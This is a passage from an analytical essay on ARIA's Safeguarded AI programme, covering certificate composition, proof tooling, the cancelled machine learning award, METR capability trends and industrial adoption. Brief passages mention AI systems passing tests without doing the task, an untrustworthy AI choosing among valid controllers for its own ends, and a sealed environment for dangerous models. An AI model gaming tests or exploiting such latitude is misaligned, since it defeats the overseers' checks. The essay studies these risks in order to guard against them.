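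Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, answer this for a broad class of systems. ARIA funded both of them through the theory call. In their simplest case a component has a state $s$, receives an input $i$, moves to the state $u(s,i)$ and shows the output $v(s)$. Let $\varphi$ mean that the state is safe, $\alpha$ that the input meets the component's assumption, and $\gamma$ that the output keeps its guarantee. A certified component satisfies two conditions:

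$$\varphi(s)\wedge\alpha(i)\Rightarrow\varphi(u(s,i)),\qquad \varphi(s)\Rightarrow\gamma(v(s))$$

The small grid fits this pattern. It guarantees a deviation of at most 0.2, assuming disturbances of at most 0.1. Suppose the disturbances come from a neighbouring network, whose certificate guarantees that they stay within 0.1 as long as the first grid's deviation stays within 0.2. Each guarantee then satisfies the other's assumption. The guarantees can depend on each other without circularity because outputs depend only on current states. If both networks are safe now, both outputs are within their guaranteed limits, so both inputs are acceptable and both networks are safe at the next step. This argument doesn't require examining the networks' joint states.

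Verification engineers have long relied on assume-guarantee reasoning. Capucci and Myers noticed that the two conditions have almost the same form as the component itself, with one line for the update and one for the output. They use category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them and how those maps combine, to turn this resemblance into a general theorem. The same rule for combining certificates covers deterministic machines, machines with random transitions and systems of differential equations. For differential equations, the certificates include Lyapunov functions, which show that a system settles down, much as falling energy shows that a pendulum will come to rest.

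This is why the programme chose category theory. Ammann points out that Petri nets, electronic circuits and the syntax trees of programs are all diagrams in the categorical sense, collections of objects related by rules. If one theory of diagrams covers them all, one language might be able to express them all. She calls this a bet, which seems right. The paper is good evidence that the approach can produce the kind of theorem the programme needs, but Capucci and Myers concentrate on the algebra and leave practical implementations to future work.

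### One reference work from 22 projects

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, more than the 10 to 16 awards Dalrymple had expected. Together, the projects were to define the syntax (rules for building expressions) and exact meaning of languages for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. The final product was to be a single dissertation-length reference work for the rest of the programme to build on. ARIA would choose one lead author during the first phase.

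Each team had to pick a problem that was plausibly critical to the whole and state what would count as solving it. Teams did not have to solve the whole problem or know all the concepts in the call. ARIA bet heavily, but not exclusively, on category theory. Nine of the 22 project titles mention it or one of its tools, such as string diagrams. Other projects come from different traditions, including Mirco Giacobbe's at the University of Birmingham on probabilistic certificates of the kind in the small example.

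Dalrymple estimated a budget of £1.9m for the second phase, which was to run until September 2026, well below the first year's £3.5m. With that estimate included, the programme's calls total £56.8m, and the unexplained excess in the later sums is £10.4m instead of £12m.

Dalrymple planned to judge the teams partly by a confidential survey of their peers twice a year, which would ask, among other things, whether the teams used one another's results. This is a reasonable way to get mathematicians to agree on a language but a poor way to find out whether a grid engineer would want it. Dalrymple expected more practical measures only after the application teams had produced test problems.

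### A database in which every theorem has a proof

The backend is the software that stores, searches and checks what people and AI systems write in these languages. In his February 2025 call, Dalrymple described a version control system with checkers for several proof formats. People would use it with AI assistants, much as programmers use AI-assisted code editors. By May 2026, Ammann was designing for AI agents as the main users. She argues that existing proof software was made for humans and won't suit many agents working in parallel on proofs several orders of magnitude larger than today's.

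Several hundred agents might be improving a grid model when one of them revises the maximum rate at which a battery can discharge. In a text file, this rate is a few characters on some line. In Ammann's design, the database stores models, specifications and proofs as structured objects, so it can find every theorem that depends on the rate and recheck only those. It can also reject the change unless it includes a proof, for instance that the backup controller still works. Every theorem in the database is then true, provided that the checker and its axioms are sound.

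The agent makes its change in a local copy and the copies synchronise later, so it doesn't have to wait for a central server or the other agents. Many checks run at the same time, close to the AI model that generates the proofs, and the agent quickly learns whether its attempt has failed. The database records failed attempts.

Changes proved correct in separate local copies can violate a constraint when the copies are merged. Suppose an unused power line can carry 100 megawatts. One agent connects a factory that needs 60, another connects a data centre that also needs 60, and each proves in its own copy that the line can carry the load. Both proofs are correct, but the line is overloaded in the combined model. Ammann wants the database to detect this when it merges the copies and to identify the violated constraint. It can do so only by checking the combined model, not each copy separately.

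Ammann's second bet is that engineers can now integrate databases, version control and proof assistants, each already mature, around AI agents. This risk differs in kind from the theory's, because the doubt is whether such software would be fast and convenient enough to use, not whether it can exist.

### Papers, but no released toolkit by autumn 2026

The theory projects have produced mathematics of the kind Capucci and Myers published. In August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the 22 projects as active and seven as closed. It did not explain the difference, and a closed project may have finished. One of the seven is Ohad Kammar's project at the University of Edinburgh on the programme's core representation. Of the 22 project titles, its title comes closest to describing the planned reference work. ARIA still described the reference work as the intended output a month before it was due.

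The software is less visible. ARIA says on its programme page that it is "building and testing" an open-source toolkit, but the page mentions no released version or outside users. Ammann's reading list includes working software, such as CatColab, the Topos Institute's environment for building models together, but she lists it as background, not as a result of the programme.

The backend and interface teams were to start in June 2025, so their go/no-go review was due around June 2026. ARIA has not announced the outcome on its programme page. When Ammann became director in the spring, ARIA said the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same, but that was before the review was due.

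A pass would be weak evidence of working tools anyway. Under the terms of the call, ARIA would judge the backend teams after a year on how well they had collected and defined the requirements, and the interface teams on a small set of tested designs. The backend contracts run until late summer 2027, so the lack of a release in 2026 is no sign of failure. But without one, nobody outside the programme has been able to test its central claim, that people or AI agents would get further with these tools than with the ones they already have.

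### Would Lean and better AI be enough?

The obvious alternative to a new language is an existing proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean 4. A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions and proofs for a small, trusted core to check. Mathematicians can define differential equations, probability distributions and sets of distributions in Lean 4, so the argument that existing languages each cover one kind of system holds for modelling languages but not for proof assistants.

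Dalrymple concedes much of this in his calls. He asked the theory teams for success criteria that a proof assistant such as Lean 4 could in principle encode, and he listed Lean among the formats the backend should support. So the claim that no proof about the real world is possible without a new language is too strong. This leaves the weaker claim that such proofs are possible without one, but too long, too slow to check and too hard for anyone to audit.

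Better AI also undermines some of that, because tedium doesn't stop an AI system from writing ten thousand lines. Ammann's main precedent is HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, which put formally verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, where it withstood sustained attacks by testers. HACMS worked without ARIA's languages. In her account, the method was held back by the effort of proving, which grew badly with the size of the system. AI might remove that obstacle using existing languages.

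Dalrymple gave the programme's reply in his interview with ARIA, arguing that better AI makes the toolkit more valuable. AI systems in training often find ways to pass tests without doing the task. A trusted proof checker is much harder to fool, because a proof has to cover every case, not only the tested ones. AI companies could therefore use the toolkit to train better models, which would in turn make better use of it. This is a good argument for having a trusted checker but a weak one for having ARIA's, because Lean's core would give the same kind of feedback.

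The programme has a better answer, which is that its tools could make models easier to audit. An AI system can write ten thousand lines of Lean about a grid, but grid engineers still have to decide whether those lines describe their grid. A language with grid-like building blocks might need only two hundred lines for the same model, and the engineers could read them. On this view, the tools matter most for the parts that humans must check, and AI increases the need for them by producing more to read. This would be easy to test by giving engineers the same model in Lean and in the new language, with errors planted in both, and counting how many they find in each.

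The need for a language makes tooling the bottleneck only if the existing languages would leave the chance of success low even with much better AI. That is plausible for a model that combines electricity, weather and disease, but much less plausible for software, whose states are discrete and which existing proof assistants already handle.

### A general language may come too late or find no users

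Dalrymple and Ammann both compare the language they hope for to the relational model, which Edgar Codd published in 1970. Codd proposed storing data in tables and letting users describe the data they wanted instead of programming the search for it. SQL, the query language that grew from his proposal, became the standard way to use a database. Ammann wants a foundation of similar reach for uncertain knowledge, with AI agents as its heaviest users.

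The comparison also shows what could go wrong. Commercial relational databases took most of a decade to appear, and the whole programme lasts less than four years. Codd's model also succeeded partly because it restricted users to certain kinds of question, which let a database work out an efficient way to answer them. Dalrymple asked for nearly the opposite, a language that covers as much as possible in short descriptions, with speed a lesser concern. The Semantic Web, his other example of a meta-ontology, is a less encouraging precedent. This general framework for machine-readable knowledge never became the universal web of data its founders hoped for.

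From the start, Dalrymple took seriously the risk that people wouldn't use the tools. He made them free to use and invited makers of videos and tutorials to apply alongside the mathematicians, so that ordinary engineers could learn the more arcane concepts. Ammann still lists the toolkit's maintenance, documentation and governance after 2027 as an open question. Some of the work would be useful even if ARIA's language didn't catch on. For example, anyone building a verification tool could use a theorem about combining certificates.

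The shift from human to AI users changes the problem, because AI agents can learn an unfamiliar notation faster than engineers can. But current models are good at Python because they were trained on so much of it, and hardly any text exists in a language that theorists are still defining. The machine learning organisation was originally going to train models until they were fluent in the language. With that award cancelled, ARIA is counting on general models to cope without special training and on AI companies to train with the toolkit once it is public. If the companies don't do so, the agents will have to learn the language from its manual.

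## The case that machine learning is the bottleneck, and whether general models have removed it

The machine learning organisation's job was to train all the specialised copies of a frontier model that the gatekeeper workflow needs, and teaching models a new notation was only a small part of that. Spending £18m on this makes sense only if general-purpose models were bad at the workflow's tasks in 2024 and would stay bad at them for much of the programme. Dalrymple doesn't argue for this assumption at length in the thesis.

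A certified controller also had to beat uncertified ones. Dalrymple's April 2025 call gives loops of language-model agents as an example. This complicates any claim that progress in general AI solves the problem, because the same progress improves the uncertified controllers. If a better model made the certified controller 10% more efficient and the uncertified one 20% more efficient, certified control would be harder to sell even though it had become easier to build.

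### Four jobs for specially trained models

The first plan divided machine learning into four subareas. Since a single organisation would do all the work, Dalrymple dropped the formal subareas in his 2024 revision and listed four technical objectives instead:

| Objective in the revision | What the AI would do | Nearest equivalent in the first plan |
|---|---|---|
| World modelling | turn experts' knowledge, papers and data into a formal model | much the same |
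| Coherent reasoning | work out what the model implies, including conditional probabilities | none |
| Safety verification | establish that an action or plan meets the specification | search for proof certificates only |
| Policy training | produce the controller and a backup for it | a training loop for controllers that the proof search could certify |

The first plan's fourth subarea was the sociotechnical work that moved to scaffolding.

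For a power grid, world modelling would start from spreadsheets of equipment ratings, engineering drawings, charts in old reports and years of sensor readings. The AI would extract the numbers, correct implausible entries and propose equations, then discuss them with the engineers comment by comment, as programmers do when they review code. Under the first plan, the models had to be able to use the scaffolding area's new language fluently. Under the revision, they only have to translate to and from "a formal language", which could have let the organisation start before the theorists had finished.

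Coherent reasoning was new. A language model asked three separate questions about a coming storm might put the chance of losing power line A at 5%, line B at 4% and both at 6%. These answers can't all be right, because losing both can't be more likely than losing either one. A program that calculates from an explicit world model avoids such contradictions, but exact calculation is usually infeasible. A grid with 300 lines, each working or failed, has about $2\times10^{90}$ possible states. Dalrymple suggested two shortcuts. One is amortised inference, which trains a neural network in advance on many questions about the model so that it can answer new ones quickly. The other keeps the exact search but uses a neural network to predict where to look first.

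Policy training meant producing the controller and its backup. The guarantee needed to cover only a fixed period, such as the next day, and to focus on harm caused by the AI system itself. Dalrymple wanted to use the verifier during training as well as afterwards. Any situation in which it found that the controller failed would become an extra training example. The verifier could also block actions it would reject, a technique called shielding, so that training didn't waste time on them. In the first plan, Dalrymple considered a verifier so fast and smooth that training could follow its gradients directly, but he doubted this was possible for any realistic world model.

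He later told applicants not to pursue the four objectives separately or in sequence, because they depend on one another. Their interdependence was also an argument for a single organisation. An easily verified controller is useful only if the verifier works, and the verifier's output means little if the world model is incoherent.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

The first plan asked for sound bounds, meaning upper limits on risk that can't be wrong if the world model is right. Dalrymple's revision also accepts estimates that become correct only as the amount of computing grows without limit, provided the method includes adversarial training. The difference is easiest to see with simulation. (The numbers here are invented.)

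Suppose a controller causes a blackout on one day in 5,000, twice the permitted rate of one in 10,000. An evaluator who simulates 3,000 random days has a 55% chance of seeing no blackout and estimating the risk as zero. The method is correct in the limit, because the estimate approaches the true rate as more days are simulated, but the evaluator can't tell how far off it is after 3,000. A better method also bounds the error for a finite number of days. For example, after 30,000 independent days without a blackout, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. A sound bound needs no confidence level, because it is proved from the model.

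These correspond roughly to levels 7, 8 and 9 on the scale that Dalrymple and his co-authors use for verifiers. Level 7 also requires an adversary to search for the worst case under Knightian uncertainties, such as a freak heatwave, because random days would almost never include it. A search that finds no failure is still weaker than a proof, because the adversary may have missed a worse heatwave.

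Dalrymple said he made the change to include every approach he wanted to explore, some of which produce only estimates. He also doubted, as we saw with the randomised certificates, that AI proof search would work. The change meant that an organisation that failed to find proofs could still deliver something useful. He widened the definition of success before anyone had started work, which is some of the best evidence that he considered the machine learning hard.

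The drawback was that the programme moved closer to the kind of evidence he had criticised. An evaluator who samples a chatbot's answers also has an estimate that improves with more samples. The remaining advantages of level 7 are the explicit world model, which others can inspect, and the search for worst cases, but the result is no longer a guarantee in the ordinary sense.

### A long application with ten pages of science

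Dalrymple wanted such models to be trained in one secure, non-profit British institution. In his plan, the AI that produces controllers and proofs is too dangerous to deploy directly, so it works inside a sealed environment and only its checked outputs leave. He also wanted the certificates to show that the solution was unique as well as correct. He doesn't explain this requirement in the call, but a plausible reason is that if many controllers meet the specification, an untrustworthy AI can choose among them for its own purposes.

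ARIA first looked for people who might found the institution. Its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* invited responses from individuals interested in joining a founding team, and from AI and infrastructure companies that might set up an affiliate. The short form was open to anyone interested in a technical, executive or advisory role. This suggests that ARIA did not have an existing organisation in mind.

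The first phase then offered up to five teams a share of £1m to prepare a full proposal, which was in effect an application for the £18m and their only required output. Each team was to have the equivalent of one or two full-time people for three and a half months. An equal split among five teams would give each £200,000 for at most seven person-months of work, which is generous. The money could also cover legal and accounting advice on setting up an organisation. The teams could meet at least twice with Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning researcher who served as the programme's scientific director.

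By June 2025, ARIA had funded "a handful of teams", according to Dalrymple's call for the main phase. ARIA doesn't name them on its funding page. Teams that missed the first deadline could send a three-page proposal until mid-August. If it was good enough, they could join the meetings but would receive no funding. The main phase was open to everyone, including teams ARIA hadn't funded before.

The instructions for the main application show how much Dalrymple cared about the institution. Applicants had up to 10 pages for five technical questions and up to 40 for nine organisational ones. He wanted evidence, ideally letters, that named researchers would join if the bid succeeded, in addition to the outside funding and governance plans described earlier. Applicants also had to explain how they would make features such as non-profit status as hard as possible to change later, and how they would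 keep most of the work in Britain.

One of the technical questions was how applicants would use increasingly automated AI research to speed up their own. So even before the cancellation, Dalrymple expected general models to do part of the organisation's work. The bet was that a specialist team using those models would make more progress than the models' developers would make incidentally.

### How ARIA stopped the award

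ARIA planned to close applications on 1 October 2025, review them by 27 October and notify applicants on 17 November. But on 28 November it announced that it wouldn't make the award. Azimuth's blog post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), about a meeting in Edinburgh of 60 people from the programme, had reported on 20 November that Dalrymple had recently changed the plan.

In the interview with ARIA, Dalrymple recalled telling Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that it was "more likely than not" that he would select no team. A dedicated machine learning group seemed much less valuable to him than it had at the start, because he now expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon anyway. The chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible so late in the process, but he quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive when they called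 him.

His evidence was that every new frontier model in the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He stressed that he was responding to a run of four or five models, since any one could have been a fluke.

The account is unusually candid for a public funder, but Dalrymple doesn't claim in it that general models could already do the four jobs. He also doesn't say which capabilities he expected for each objective, or when.

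### A weak field would explain it too

A funder that expects to reject every applicant may have lost interest in the work or received poor applications. There were reasons to fear poor applications. Both 2024 versions of the thesis left open whether strong enough participants would come forward in Britain or move there. The award called for a team that could do frontier machine learning and also set up a secure non-profit, with at least £3.6m from other backers. Applicants had only six months between the first-phase call and the final deadline. People with the technical skills could earn far more at AI companies, which couldn't receive the grant.

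The bids' chances of success weren't independent, because a change in Dalrymple's view of general AI would have lowered the value of all of them at once, including very good ones. Treating them as independent still gives a rough sense of how pessimistic Dalrymple must have been. If there were five serious bids, their average chance of success would have to be below about 13% for it to be "more likely than not" that all five would fail.

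It is unclear from the interview whether Dalrymple was speaking before or after applications closed. He says he hadn't thought of abandoning the selection "so close to applications closing", which puts the conversation around 1 October. If it took place before the deadline, he hadn't yet read the final proposals, although he had probably met the first-phase teams and knew roughly what they would offer.

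ARIA's later behaviour fits his explanation better than a weak field of applicants alone. If ARIA had still thought the work was worth £18m, it could have reopened the call, admitted universities or divided the objectives among several groups. Instead it spent the money elsewhere. This isn't decisive, because a new call would have left an organisation less than two years to work. ARIA has not published the number of applications or its assessments of them.

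Both explanations are probably partly true. To justify the award, a team had to add a lot to what would happen anyway. Faster progress elsewhere made that harder, especially for new organisations that still needed a chief executive and a secure building. An excellent existing laboratory might have managed it even in late 2025.

### METR's trend before and after the decision

METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. The chart in ARIA's interview used data from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

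METR's next version, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), showed faster growth. The time horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. So progress continued after Dalrymple's decision, but METR can no longer measure the pace precisely. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling about every four months.

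In her 2026 thesis, Ammann cites METR's later figures and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Version 1.0 of the programme thesis appeared in February 2024, just before this acceleration, which helps explain why a reasonable plan from that time looked out of date in late 2025.

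The machine learning organisation would have worked through 2026 and 2027. Over two years, the task length grows about elevenfold if it doubles every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubles every four. Either way, the organisation would have been adapting models that their makers kept replacing with much better ones. Some of its training data and methods would have carried over to new models, but other work would have been obsolete within months.

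METR's trend is still indirect evidence about the gatekeeper workflow, partly because a 50% success rate is more useful for some tasks than others. When an AI searches for a proof, a trusted program rejects every failed attempt. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, ten attempts will all fail only about once in a thousand times, so a model that is wrong half the time is very useful. But when an AI drafts a world model, no program can pick out the good draft, so an AI that is wrong half the time leaves engineers with a lot of checking.

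### Proofs and verified code have arrived

The "by default" claim is strongest for formal proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean. Hubert and colleagues described it in *Nature* in November 2025, the month of ARIA's announcement. They translated a large collection of mathematical problems into Lean automatically and trained the system by reinforcement learning on millions of the resulting statements, with Lean checking every proof. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on them before trying again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. It needed days of computing, whereas human contestants have nine hours over two days.

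Ren and colleagues used a general model more directly in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025). The general model broke each theorem into smaller claims, and a smaller specialised model proved them one at a time. The researchers then trained a large model on the assembled proofs, and it solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a standard set based largely on school competitions. On PutnamBench, a much harder set from an American university competition, it solved 49 of 658, or about 7%. These results are best taken as a lower limit, because they date from spring 2025 and models have improved a good deal since.

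Both research groups had to do specialised training of the kind ARIA wanted to fund, rather than use an off-the-shelf chatbot. But "by default" means without ARIA's money, and on that reading the two systems support Dalrymple. Wealthy companies were already training AI to find machine-checked proofs, with far more computing power than £18m would buy.

Verified software is closer to the programme's needs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues asked ordinary language models to write programs for 12,504 formal specifications and prove that each program met its specification. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. The problems differed between languages, so the tools explain only part of the gaps. On an older Dafny task, in which a model only has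 to complete the proof of an existing program, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, which is the kind of progress Dalrymple meant.

Ammann's main example for 2026 is larger but involves no proof. In *MirrorCode*, a study by Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help. The researchers estimated that human engineers would need two to 17 weeks for the same job. A model that reimplements a program has a good way to find its mistakes, because it can compare its output with the original's.

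In all of these tasks, somebody else has supplied the goal in a form a computer can check. Training works well under those conditions, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to do it. These tasks cover most of the proof-search part of safety verification, at least for mathematics and ordinary software. General coding agents can also help with coherent reasoning, because they can write a program that calculates probabilities from a model instead of guessing them. Results on Olympiad problems are little evidence of whether such programs would be fast and accurate enough for a national grid.

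### Nobody can automatically check a world model

Some parts of world modelling are routine and have probably become easier without dedicated effort. In 2024 Dalrymple proposed separate fine-tuned models for reading spreadsheets, charts, engineering drawings and scientific papers. General models now do many of these jobs as standard, so a specialist organisation would add less than it would have two years earlier.

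Deciding how uncertain the model should be is harder. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Engineers can test this for common events. If an AI-written model gives each of a thousand lines a 1% chance of failing in a year, and 30 fail instead of about ten, engineers can see that the model is badly wrong.

Blackouts are too rare for such a test. Suppose a model implies that a controller causes one blackout in 10,000 days and the true rate is ten times higher. After three years, there is still a one-in-three chance that no blackout has happened. Even if one has, the engineers can hardly estimate a rate from a single event. An AI company also cannot use rare blackouts as a training signal, as it can use accepted and rejected proofs.

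AI systems might still become good at this indirectly, by learning from common failures and from physics how rare ones arise. METR's tasks and the proof benchmarks don't measure whether they do. A direct test would give several AI systems a power grid's data up to a certain date, have each write a formal model, and score those formal models on the equipment faults and demand of the following years. The machine learning organisation would have needed such tests, because the call required it to propose metrics for each objective and measure off-the-shelf tools against them. Without that organisation, ARIA has no public baseline for judging whether general models have caught up.

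A specialist organisation would have faced the same problem, and £18m would not have produced centuries of blackout data. So even if world modelling has lagged behind general progress in machine learning, the cancelled award would not necessarily have fixed that.

### Certificates for learned controllers work on small systems

There is direct research on proving things about neural controllers, and it gives a less encouraging picture than the results for software. The usual approach trains two neural networks, a controller and a certificate. Žikelić and colleagues, whose work Dalrymple cited in the thesis, use a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale. Like the certificate for random disturbances in the last section, it is a nonnegative function $V$ of the system's state. To show that the controller reaches its target with probability at least $p$ without first entering an unsafe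 state, $V$ has to satisfy three conditions:

- $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $1/(1-p)$ in every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches its target, $V$ falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step, wherever it is below the unsafe level.

For $p=0.9999$, the unsafe level is 10,000. A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and tends to fall has at most a one in 10,000 chance of reaching that level, which guarantees safety with a probability of at least 0.9999.

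A neural network can learn such a function from sampled states, but checking samples doesn't prove the conditions hold everywhere. A verifier therefore divides the whole state space into small cells and checks the conditions at one point in each, with enough margin to cover the most that the functions could change within the cell. If a check fails, the verifier returns the cell as a counterexample and training resumes. This repeats until every cell passes.

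The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 intervals for each variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells, one with four has 100 million, and one with ten has $10^{20}$. An electricity grid has thousands of variables. High safety levels increase the number of cells further, because a function that has to rise from 1 to 10,000 is steep, and steep functions need smaller cells.

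Badings, Koops, Junges and Jansen largely solved the steepness problem in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2025). They work with the logarithm of $V$, which turns a climb from 1 to a million into a climb from 0 to about 14. Using this and a better way of estimating steepness, they verified controllers at probabilities as high as 99.9999%, well beyond the one-in-10,000 limit in Dalrymple's example. But their test systems had only a few variables.

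Another way to handle larger problems is to divide the task. Žikelić, Lechner, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional policy learning in stochastic control systems with formal guarantees*, trained a separate controller and certificate for each leg of a route and then combined them. They tested this on a simulated robot moving through a nine-room layout. The guaranteed probabilities for each leg multiply, so five legs at 99% each give about 95% for the whole route.

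The results are better for digital hardware, where the states are discrete. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe and colleagues trained neural networks as certificates for chip designs and checked the certificates with an exact solver. Their method outperformed leading academic and commercial tools on a set of standard designs. Giacobbe and Alessandro Abate, another specialist in learned certificates, both lead theory projects that ARIA still lists as active.

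All of this work involves training new networks for each system, and none of it shows a frontier model certifying a complex controller as a by-product of its general abilities. Ammann also treats the problem as unsolved. She writes that finding a conventional proof for a neural network controlling a power grid "may not be tractable" and calls neural certificates a promising alternative. She wants the tooling area's backend to store these certificates and return counterexamples to the AI agents searching for certificates. Part of the cancelled work has therefore moved to tooling, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all of that work will arrive by default.

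Dalrymple has a good reply, though. Training a certificate and checking it is a programming job with an automatic test at the end, which is the kind of work coding agents are getting better at. An agent could try hundreds of network designs and verification methods overnight. If the difficulty is finding the right design, general progress should help a great deal. If the difficulty is the number of cells, agents need to discover a new mathematical method, because more attempts with existing ones won't be enough. The published results don't show which difficulty limits systems the size of a grid, and for a funder that is the most important open question about machine learning.

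It would also be fairly easy to investigate. ARIA could publish a family of grid problems with two, four, ten and fifty variables, and record each quarter the largest that any off-the-shelf agent can certify. Dalrymple had asked for application areas with problems at several scales for much the same reason. An increase in the number of variables would support his decision, but it would count heavily against it if the number stayed at four while METR's figures kept doubling.

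### The institution that ARIA did not create

Better general models can't replace everything that the award would have paid for. The organisation was going to take over maintenance of the backend and interface code in the late summer of 2027, according to the timetable in Dalrymple's calls. The cancellation left the toolkit without that long-term maintainer. The organisation's staff would also have run the secure facility where dangerous models could work on controllers and proofs. A diverse board, whose sole mission was to serve humanity at large, would have overseen what the organisation deployed and released.

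The sociotechnical teams still study how such decisions should be made, but they have no organisation of this kind to advise. Dalrymple had planned for them to test the organisation's decisions by looking for weaknesses in its procedures. The organisation was also meant to share safety-critical methods with counterparts abroad, and no British body has that job.

ARIA's reliance on AI companies is also awkward. Dalrymple had barred for-profit companies from receiving the award because he didn't expect them to meet his standards of governance and security. Since the cancellation, the programme has depended on for-profit companies for its most capable AI. If one of them learns to train systems that reliably follow any formal specification, including a harmful one, ARIA will have no say in who uses those systems.

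The award could not have prevented that. A secure non-profit can keep its own methods secret, but this achieves little if companies develop the same methods independently. Dalrymple's forecast therefore weakens the case for secrecy as well as the case for the research. The gatekeeper design also reduces the need to trust the companies, since a small checker can reject a bad proof from any model.

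The checker protects against bad proofs, but not against a supplier that changes its model, withdraws access or refuses to let outsiders run it in a sealed environment. ARIA could have created a smaller institution to deal with those problems, without trying to train better models than the companies do. It would have needed secure computers, agreements for access to models and a decision-making board, and would perhaps have cost much less than £18m. In the interview, Dalrymple explains why the research had become less valuable, but he doesn't discuss whether ARIA considered keeping the institution without the research.

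## The case that adoption in real industries is the bottleneck

A valid certificate doesn't oblige a grid operator to install a controller. Dalrymple concedes in the thesis that a system's safety doesn't matter "unless it is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". If operators keep using the alternatives, the certified system prevents no accidents. The applications area therefore had to deploy a gatekeeper in a real industry and outperform that industry's existing practice.

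Dalrymple's hope that rival developers would agree on this route also depended on adoption. In his simplified game-theoretic model, developers decide whether to commit to a long period in which they use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees. He assumes that they now expect this period to last 30 years and to earn them 3% of what unconstrained AI would, so nobody wants the agreement. A successful programme would change these expectations to 13 years and 6%. Each developer would then have good reason to cooperate as long as the others did. The figures are rough assumptions, but a theorem alone can't raise the percentage because it measures expected earnings.

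The applications call of August 2024 made the sceptic easier to refute. In the thesis, the sceptic claims that nobody would use certified systems, but in the call Dalrymple has the sceptic claim that they would add no economic value beyond mainstream AI. He also makes actual use by an operator a "stretch goal". A team could therefore refute the sceptic in the call by showing that a system would add economic value, even if nobody would use it.

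Suppose an operator compares two AI controllers with its current practice. The figures are invented, in millions of pounds a year:

| | Savings | Expected cost of accidents | Upkeep of the world model | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Certified AI | 80 | 5 | 30 | 45 |

The operator should choose certified AI. But if general progress halves the accident cost of ordinary AI, ordinary AI is worth £65m and becomes the better choice. It is also the better choice if the operator doesn't have to pay for the blackouts it causes, or if the world model costs £50m a year to maintain. A regulator could reverse these results by banning ordinary AI from control rooms. The case for certified AI is therefore strongest where someone already excludes ordinary AI.

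### Seven criteria for a first application

Dalrymple listed seven criteria that an area suitable for an early demonstration would probably meet. Each involves an assumption or excludes something:

| Criterion | Requirement | Assumption or exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | The same problem comes in sizes from almost trivial to beyond today's methods | Assumes that small versions teach something about large ones |
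| Known in principle | Scientists broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it | Excludes areas where the world model needs new research |
| Predictable in principle | Small errors about the starting state don't ruin the forecast | Excludes chaotic systems |
| Need for high trust | Unreliability is keeping AI and automation out | Assumes that a guarantee would let them in |
| No bias, or a plan for it | Hidden prejudice in data or language models won't end up in the world model | Makes areas such as crime hard to include |
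| Large-scale relevance | Benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year | Assumes that whoever benefits can pay for the system |
| Existing baseline | Somebody already handles large cases, approximately or at high cost | Assumes that records of current practice are good enough for a comparison |

The call requires a total value of billions of pounds, which is roughly the same standard, because a benefit of £200m a year for 20 years, discounted at 3.5%, is worth £2.8bn today.

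The argument for adoption depends mostly on the trust criterion. If unreliability is what keeps AI out of an industry, a guarantee removes the obstacle, and all the savings from automation count in the guarantee's favour. But an industry may have other reasons for not using AI, such as unusable data, and it would have to deal with those before a guarantee could help.

### What settled science leaves untested

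The requirement that a system be known is easy to confuse with the requirement that it be predictable. The physics of the atmosphere is well known, but small errors in today's measurements grow so fast that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next month. A power grid meets both requirements, at least over short periods, because engineers know the equations and a small error in the measured frequency doesn't drastically change the forecast for the next minute.

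These criteria make for a cleaner test of adoption, because missing science is unlikely to be the reason a project fails in a well-understood industry. But a success would leave the hardest modelling untested. The shared model of catastrophic risks that Dalrymple ultimately wanted would have to cover how people behave in an epidemic or respond to a manipulative AI system, and there are no agreed equations for either.

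Dalrymple applied the criteria flexibly. His list of possible areas includes weather prediction, epidemiology and robots working among people, each of which fits at least one criterion poorly. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann treats scientific modelling of epidemics, ecosystems and economies as a separate frontier, where verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, a much weaker standard because a consistent model can still be wrong.

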